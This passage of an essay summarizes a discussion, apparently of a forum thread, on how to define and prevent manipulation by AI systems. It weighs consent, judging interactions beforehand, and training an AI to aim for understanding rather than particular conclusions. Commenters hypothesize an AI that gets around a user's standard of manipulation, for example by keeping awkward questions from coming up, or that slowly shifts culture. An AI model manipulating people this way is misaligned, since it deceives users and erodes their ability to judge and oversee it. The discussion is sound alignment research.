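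Another commenter replied that an AI that really wanted ponies would look for methods that worked on the user without meeting the user's definition of manipulation. It might arrange for the awkward question never to come up, or for someone else to ask it. Everything would seem fine to a person inside the situation, even though it would look like severe manipulation to someone considering it beforehand.

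The defender answered that an AI whose strongest desire is to follow instructions would use all its intelligence to avoid manipulating people, and would not look for ways around its own standard. This is a good answer for such an AI, but it assumes that training has already produced the right motive. The standard protects much less against an AI that wants to get around it.

Consent has similar limits. People can agree in advance to therapy or coaching, and may then welcome influence that would otherwise be manipulative. But as another participant pointed out, a fair number of clients later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them. People who agree to be influenced are partly predicting how the therapist or coach will behave, and they can be wrong.

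Byrnes accepts that AIs could learn to judge interactions as people do, and notes that this will seem the obvious solution to people who work on language models. The judgement would have to be made before the interaction, because someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards. Byrnes still worries that an AI could slowly change the culture that people's judgements come from. This worry is most serious for systems that pursue their own long-term goals. For an assistant without such goals, ordinary judgement may be good enough.

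### Caring about understanding but not conclusions

The most direct answer to Byrnes's argument about teaching is to let an AI optimize people's beliefs only for limited purposes. One commenter suggests that AIs helping to write the rules for future models could explain the relevant considerations, but should ignore what people will then do with the rules. If the AI thought the likely result was a mistake, it could leave a note explaining why in terms people can follow, but it should not frame the discussion to bring about a different result.

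Another proposal is that the AI should aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If it discovered a strong argument that AI systems were misaligned, it would keep improving its explanation until people understood the argument. If they then rejected the argument because of a bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias.

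This proposal handles the prosecutor better than the other definitions do. An investigator rewarded for the accuracy of the judge's beliefs, rather than for convictions, would choose the investigation that reveals the truth, because it reduces the Brier score to zero. The investigator would still have a reason to communicate. Designers could also measure the accuracy of the judge's beliefs, at least for questions whose answers they can check later. An AI trained this way could still explain new ideas.

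It does not fully answer Byrnes, who points out that beliefs and desires are entangled. A sincere teacher can also be wrong. One commenter observes that someone who patiently explains a conspiracy theory may have the same motives as someone who explains a fact. An AI would therefore need reliable beliefs of its own as well as the right attitude to other people's beliefs.

Armstrong's problem also arises when time is short. An AI that has made a thousand discoveries and has an hour to explain them must decide which ones matter, and the example of options A and B shows that an accurate but partial account can leave someone worse off. Designers could reduce this problem by having the AI mainly answer people's questions, so that the listener chooses most of the subjects. But people cannot ask about discoveries they have never heard of, so the AI would still have to judge which of these they would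 want to know about.
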